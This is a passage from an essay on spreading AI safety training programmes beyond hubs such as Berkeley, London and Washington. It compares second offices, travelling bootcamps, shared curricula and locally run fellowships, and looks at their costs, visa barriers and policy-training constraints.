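A new site also starts without a reputation. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)* is a funding proposal for a four-week bootcamp in June 2025, based on ARENA's curriculum and taught partly by ARENA or MATS alumni. The organisers planned not to use the ARENA name, so even an employer in London who knows ARENA may have to find out what completing STARA means. The organisers expected participants to be more local and more junior than ARENA's. They argued that Singapore's small AI safety community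 needed an early, visible success to win support from government agencies.

Finally, a programme needs someone to sign the lease and pay the stipends. A small group can use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a project's money and legal obligations for a fee. IAPS can hire people in many countries, but not all.

### Why policy training is the hardest to move

An engineer who learns to test AI models in Sydney can do the same work in London, but a policy fellow mostly learns how one government works and meets the people who work in it. Someone who has spent a year finding out which Senate committee handles chip exports would have to start again in Brussels.

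Requirements for citizenship, clearances or degrees also leave some government posts with far fewer possible candidates, as *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes.

Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2023* shows that little of a policy programme can be moved to another city or country. The fellowship accepted only EU citizens with a degree. Fellows joined a reading group from home and attended two training weeks in Brussels. Some then spent about five months at a host organisation, while others got a month of help with applications to the European Commission, political parties and similar employers. The organisers could have run the reading group from anywhere, but the rest of the programme depended on Brussels. They referred people interested in American policy to programmes in the United States.

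Those programmes have restrictions of their own. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a notice about the Horizon fellowship, lists US citizens and green card holders among the people who can apply. Green card holders are permanent residents, but they normally aren't eligible for a security clearance. They can therefore join the fellowship but normally can't take posts it might lead to that require a clearance.

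GovAI had to adapt its London fellowship for Washington. *DC Fellowship 2025/26* presented the first round as a local edition of the existing programme and listed history, sociology and philosophy among the relevant subjects. For 2027, GovAI calls the fellowship bipartisan and names cybersecurity, auditing and China studies instead. It also mentions that its staff, alumni and affiliates have worked at the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, two think tanks on the American right. These changes make sense in Washington, where the party in power can change every few years and many of the people a fellow needs to know change with it.

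GovAI offers its Applied Track, the part of its training most useful to non-researchers, in London but not yet in Washington, the city with the most policy jobs. Its Washington fellows still do research projects.

Horizon may be expanding beyond Washington. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, mentions state-level fellowships in Texas but gives no dates, hosts or number of places. The same entry credits Horizon with more than 150 placements, far more than Horizon reported in early 2026, so the wiki isn't reliable enough to confirm the expansion.

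If the Texas fellowships go ahead, they will need a different calendar. The Texas Legislature normally meets for up to 140 days from January in odd-numbered years. Most Horizon fellows start work in the summer, when the legislative session has usually just ended.

### Visas and the right to work

A second site may not help foreign applicants who can't get permission to attend it. MATS provides J-1 exchange visas for its Berkeley office and suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa, but it offers no visa support for London. London works for people who already have the right to be in Britain, but someone who needs a visa for both countries could lose both options and would then need a mentor who accepts remote fellows.

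GovAI's Washington fellowship and IAPS's Washington track accept only people who already have the right to work in the United States, which can rule out qualified applicants from other countries. IAPS can't provide British work visas either.

The Generator Residency also offers J-1 sponsorship, but the visa covers only the training. A resident who is then offered a job in Berkeley usually needs a different visa, and a small nonprofit that wants an operations manager next month may not be willing to wait for it or to pay an immigration lawyer.

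### Five ways to work in several places

Organisers have tried at least five arrangements, with very different amounts of central control.

| Arrangement | Example | Who controls quality | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second office | GovAI in London and Washington | GovAI, using the same selection criteria | Stipend of £12,000 or $21,000 |
| Second office | MATS in Berkeley and London | Mentors and MATS's research managers | Stipend of $5,000 a month in autumn 2026, plus computing, housing and meals |
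| Joint start, then a choice of site | IAPS | Mentors and IAPS's fellowship staff | Stipend of $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 at an office |
| Travelling bootcamp | ML4Good | ML4Good selects and teaches, with help from local partners | About €30,000 per camp |
| Shared curriculum | TARA | TARA, using ARENA's exercises | A$899 per participant in the pilot |
| Local organisation with mentors abroad | AI Safety South Africa | The local staff, with research oversight from a funder | About $20,500 per fellow |

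These costs can't be compared directly. For GovAI, MATS and IAPS, they cover only what fellows receive. TARA's figure leaves out the organisers' time.

### Second offices

A second office gives an organisation the most control, because its own staff choose and support the fellows in both cities. GovAI now runs its London and Washington fellowships on the same dates and selects fellows for both in the same months, so staff can follow one calendar. The schedule was less settled in the first Washington round, when GovAI asked applicants whether they preferred to start in autumn 2025 or winter 2026.

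GovAI pays each fellow about a third more in Washington than in London. The Washington stipend rose from $18,000 in the first round to $21,000 for 2027, while London's is £12,000, or $15,600 at $1.30 to the pound. GovAI also made an exception in Washington to its full-time attendance requirement. Think-tank researchers, government staff and other professionals already doing relevant work there may be able to attend part-time, which helps GovAI reach people who would not leave a good policy job for three months.

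Most MATS fellows work in Berkeley. Those in London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer to stay in the UK. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* says that only a few of that round's mentors were based there. When MATS ran an extension of its spring 2024 programme in both cities, fellows visited Google DeepMind's London office to discuss their projects with researchers. They also attended talks that LISA organised with groups such as Apollo Research and BlueDot. The London staff started a weekly series of short talks and later handed it to LISA.

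MATS could do this because London was already a hub. In a city with no equivalent of LISA or DeepMind, its staff would have had to find the speakers, the office and much of the audience themselves. Even in London, a MATS research manager had to arrange catering and look for new premises, and every additional office needs somebody to do this work.

Neither GovAI nor MATS publishes separate career results for its two cities, so it is unclear whether fellows do equally well in both, or whether those at the smaller MATS office make fewer contacts.

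### A joint start in Washington

IAPS's spring 2027 fellows will spend the first two weeks, from 22 February to 5 March, together in Washington, where they will meet their supervisors, train in AI policy, work on their project plans and attend briefings and social events. For the remaining ten weeks, they can work in Washington, in London or remotely. IAPS pays for travel and accommodation for the first two weeks.

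Every fellow meets weekly with a mentor and separately with an IAPS coordinator, and can get comments on unfinished work from IAPS staff. Fellows can choose an Applied Track, in which people from government, operations or grantmaking do practical policy work. Past fellows have run policy workshops and helped to assess grant applications. Fellows can do this sort of work from Washington, which they can't do at GovAI.

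The sites still aren't equal. Fellows in either office get a desk and an extra $3,000, but IAPS warns that London will have less going on. Fellows in Washington get lunch every day, regular events and visits from other policy experts. They say the relationships they form in the office are among the most valuable parts of the programme. Remote fellows have to get most of this from two weeks in February and March.

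Fellows also have to get their own American visas to attend the joint start, though IAPS can write a letter of invitation. Somebody whose visa arrives late would miss the part of the programme designed to make remote work easier. A fellow who hopes to join the British civil service will spend the most sociable fortnight of the programme meeting people in Washington instead of London.

This arrangement probably works best for people who already have a job or family elsewhere and want to work on American or international policy. More than half of the last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. This may mean three months is too short, or that many fellows didn't have a job to go to yet.

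### A bootcamp that travels

ML4Good runs a short course in different countries instead of opening offices. It began in France in 2022, after its founder tried hackathons, talks and online courses and decided that a bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety. By spring 2025 it had also run the course in Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil and Colombia.

Carolina Oliveira, who then worked for ML4Good, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a camp cost €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of about 20 participants. The cheapest camp cost €22,000 for 20 people over eight days. The most expensive cost about €40,000, partly because the team had planned for 30 people and only 26 came. Teachers, assistants and cooks are the largest expense, followed by the venue, which costs far more in Britain than in Brazil or Colombia.

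ML4Good had two full-time employees and was running 12 camps that year. At the average price, those camps would have cost about €360,000 and trained about 240 people. Oliveira wouldn't disclose the annual budget, so the full cost per participant, including the two salaries, may be higher.

The central team handles selection and the curriculum. A typical camp gets 130 to 150 applications. Staff read them all without AI, interview about 40 people for 15 minutes each and accept about 20. They added the interview because applicants had begun to use chatbots to imitate motivation in the written application.

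Partners supply local knowledge. In 2024, ML4Good advertised for partners to help find a venue, recruit in the country and run the event. It was already working with the Condor Initiative on a camp in Brazil. It also advertised for individual organisers to work about 150 hours over four months, and described the role as a way to test whether operations suited them. Each new site can therefore train an operations worker as well as its participants.

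The first camp in Asia took place in Singapore in September 2025. According to *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* (2025), a participant's account, Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub was the main coordinator. The 14 participants came from Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan, China and Japan. Mike Zijdel of Catalyze Impact was one of the speakers. The participant who wrote the account had been unsure about entering AI safety, and left believing that people without advanced degrees could contribute, including through field-building.

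ML4Good now has a governance and strategy track that covers operations, media and field-building as well as policy. About 40% of the track's first curriculum came from the technical course. In spring 2026, ML4Good planned governance camps in Europe and South Africa, and technical camps in both places and in Canada. ML4Good (2026) then announced four more camps in Britain and France for the autumn, two of them on governance and strategy. Applicants must live in or near the camp's region.

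Oliveira reported that the team struggled to reach motivated people who had no connection to AI safety, and that its two employees found it hard to manage several camps when they sometimes overlapped. Two inexperienced teaching assistants also couldn't cope with 20 participants by themselves, so ML4Good sometimes pairs a teacher with someone who is learning to lead a later camp.

The larger weakness is that ML4Good offered little follow-up after the eight-day programme beyond news updates and occasional meetings at conferences. Participants in London can go to an event at LISA the following week, but those in a city without an AI safety group may not meet anyone else from the field for months.

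A good local partner can help a programme open in a new city or country. The Condor Initiative ran its own camp in South Africa for 24 participants in November 2024. It reported on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, that a quarter of them went on to develop AI safety groups or similar support for others. They included the founders of university groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. A third of the participants applied for entry-level positions, and all of those applicants passed the initial screening, but only about two reached the later stages. The camp seems to have been better at starting local groups than at getting people hired.

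### A borrowed curriculum in the Asia-Pacific

TARA used ARENA's exercises, with permission, to teach people who couldn't spend a month in London. Its organisers ran a pilot in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. They received 46 applications and accepted 21 people, 19 of whom finished. Participants met in person every Saturday from 9.30 to 5, while a teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, helped both groups online.

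The organisers had to change the course to fit around full-time jobs. They covered roughly one ARENA day a week, and the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that speed, so they left out reinforcement learning. They also charged a deposit of A$150 and returned A$165 to everyone who finished. This may have helped with attendance, but participants probably had other reasons to value the Saturday sessions, since on average they rated their chances of finishing the material alone at only 42%.

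The pilot cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant. Each extra participant would have cost about A$382, until there were too many for one teaching assistant. These figures are low partly because companies and universities lent rooms for free, and the organisers were volunteers or had other grants. After a reader's comment, the organisers added a warning that the true cost would be much higher, but they still expected the model to be 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship.

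Paid teachers will account for part of the difference. *Zac Broeren's Quick Takes* (Broeren, 2026) advertised teaching posts for the second round of 2026 at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, which comes to A$14,560 per teacher over 14 weeks. Earlier in the year, TARA planned for each assistant to support about 26 people across two cities. At that ratio, teaching alone would cost about A$560 per participant, which is still very little.

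Most of the pilot's faults were ordinary: preparation was rushed, the organisers didn't interview applicants or test their coding, and some participants felt held back when paired with someone of a very different ability. The most serious fault the organisers admitted was that they hadn't given people enough help or contacts afterwards. ARENA's participants get some of this simply by spending five weeks at LISA, but TARA, though it successfully copied ARENA's lessons, had no similar shared workplace.

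9 of the 15 graduates TARA could track had found a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. If the four it couldn't track found neither, the share of all 19 graduates would be 47%.

TARA grew quickly after the pilot. It aimed for seven cities in early 2026, and its founder, Kyriacos, later reported about 75 accepted participants in six of them, all but Taipei, with nine places still open after the original deadline. For the second round, TARA named 12 possible cities, including Hong Kong, Auckland and three in India, and planned to choose among them based on the number and strength of applicants. This is a sensible way to avoid paying for an empty classroom, but someone in a city with few applicants could be accepted on merit and still have no course to attend.

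One commenter on the pilot pointed out that hardly anyone would travel abroad for a part-time course. TARA's classes in different countries therefore don't compete much for students, since a class in Manila will mostly attract people who couldn't have joined one in Melbourne.

Courses like this often depend on one or two very committed people. The Singapore proposal would have used extra money to hire more operations staff because its organisers were at risk of burnout. In *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*, an organiser in Finland recalls preparing for a two-week course by imagining that everyone else would drop out. A shared curriculum saves such people months of writing, but they still have to find a room, recruit participants and turn up every Saturday. The published accounts also come from organisers who ran a programme, since groups that gave up after two weeks have less reason to write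 a retrospective, and TARA's account was partly an appeal for funding.

### A local organisation with mentors abroad

AI Safety South Africa, a nonprofit in Cape Town, tested whether a local organisation could run a full-time fellowship with most of its mentors on other continents. The three-month fellowship, which ended in April 2026, covered cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work with people and with one another. It was for researchers, so it provides only indirect evidence about training people for operations or policy jobs.

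The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes how the foundation shared the work with AI Safety South Africa. The foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, while AI Safety South Africa ran the programme using methods from PIBBSS, an established research fellowship. The mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT, the University of Toronto and other institutions. Research managers guided the ten fellows and coached them on their careers throughout. The University of Cape Town hosted the final presentations, which more than 80 people attended.

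A new programme in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in a hundred, so a programme there could attract plenty of interest, at least when it offered well-known mentors and paid for everything. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised flights from anywhere in the world, accommodation and $3,000 a month.

Money was a bigger problem. The organisers wrote in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* that they could pay for only six fellows, which they considered too few for them to benefit from one another's company. They wanted 12 to 15 and eventually had ten. The foundation had pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raised another $35,000, though they expected it to drop the condition.

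The Cape Town programme cost about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends made up 46% of that, accommodation 10% and research managers 9%. Office space cost about $410 per fellow, and fiscal sponsorship cost four times as much. MATS spent about $30,000 per fellow on stipends and computing alone over ten weeks. Cape Town was clearly cheaper, although a company donated some of its computing and its fellows received smaller stipends.

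The organisers chose Cape Town partly to help researchers who struggle to get visas for the usual hubs, and the fellows came from eight countries, including Sudan, China, India and Brazil. They also wanted to make Cape Town a hub. These aims conflict slightly, because a fellow who goes home after the programme does less for the city than one who stays. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, said the fellowship had proved that the organisation could run "world-class programmes" there. It did show that the organisation could recruit good mentors and complete a demanding programme. It will take longer to find out whether fellows get jobs and whether any of those jobs are in Africa.

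An operations fellowship on the same model would need mentors based in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa's operations team could perhaps supervise one or two fellows, but not ten.

### When a second site saves money

The cost of working in several places depends on what the sites can share. Suppose a programme spends $600,000 on central work such as its curriculum, selection and leadership. Each site costs another $400,000 for local staff and an office, and each participant costs $25,000. With *s* sites and *n* participants in total:

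Average cost per participant = ($600,000 + $400,000 × *s*) / *n* + $25,000

| Sites and participants | Total cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One site of 30 | $1.75 million | $58,000 |
| Two sites of 30 | $2.9 million | $48,000 |
| Two sites of 15 | $2.15 million | $72,000 |
| One site of 60 | $2.5 million | $42,000 |

A second site of 30 lowers the average cost per participant by about $10,000, because 60 people now share the central cost. If the programme only divides its original 30 participants between two cities, it pays $400,000 more to train the same number of people. In this example, the average falls below that of a single site of 30 only if the second site brings in more than 12 new participants, for a total of more than 42.

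Putting all 60 people in the first city (the last row) would be cheaper still, if it had enough mentors, beds and jobs for them. A second site makes financial sense when the first one is full, or when the new participants couldn't have gone there. TARA clearly meets the second condition. A Washington branch wouldn't meet it if most of its participants were Americans who would otherwise have flown to London, though the branch could still be worthwhile if it taught them more about American policy.

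The example assumes that the cost per participant is the same everywhere. A cheaper city would change the result, and so would a travelling programme, which avoids most of the $400,000 because it doesn't keep an office open between courses.

### Staying in the hubs or leaving them

The argument for concentrating programmes in a few cities is that trainees need contact with people in the field more than they need premises. Berkeley, London and Washington have employers who might hire a good operations manager, and experienced colleagues who can explain why an organisation works as it does. The Astra fellowship gave Zurek connections and a mentor as well as time to learn, but in a city with no other AI safety organisations it could have offered little more than the time.

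Hubs also attract people trained in other cities. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who had left Australia for Berkeley, later paid for TARA's pilot in Sydney and Melbourne, so Australia lost an organiser for years but then got a training programme. Whether a talented manager works in Sydney or London may not matter much to the field as a whole, but it matters a great deal to a local group that has spent two years training its only manager.

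The first reason to run programmes in more places is that some people can't move. One commenter praised the Generator Residency but complained that it was out of reach for many experienced people with families and mortgages. Distance from the hubs also held back Linnik and Ismaili. Selecting only people who can relocate favours those who are young, have no children or hold the right passport, and none of these traits makes someone better at running an organisation.

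Other governments need staff too. The Policy Innovation Lab at Stellenbosch University, which held a workshop with AI Safety South Africa in March, notes that a few institutions in the United States and Europe still do much of the research. South Africa's government can't rely on a fellowship in Washington to train its advisers, because most of the fellows wouldn't be South African and they would know more about Congress than about the parliament in Cape Town. Policy training is therefore the hardest kind to copy and the kind most needed in more than one country.

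How widely a programme should spread depends on its purpose. Introductory courses can run almost anywhere, because they are cheap and their participants don't need a job at the end. Technical courses can run wherever there are enough applicants to fill them, provided someone introduces the graduates to employers elsewhere. Residencies for operations staff and field-builders should mostly stay near organisations that can supervise and hire them, at least until remote jobs are more common.

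Organisers of a policy programme should look for hosts before fellows. If three ministries or think tanks in a capital agree to host a fellow for six months, a small local programme has a good chance of working. If none will, a better curriculum won't help, and the money would probably do more good as a travel grant.
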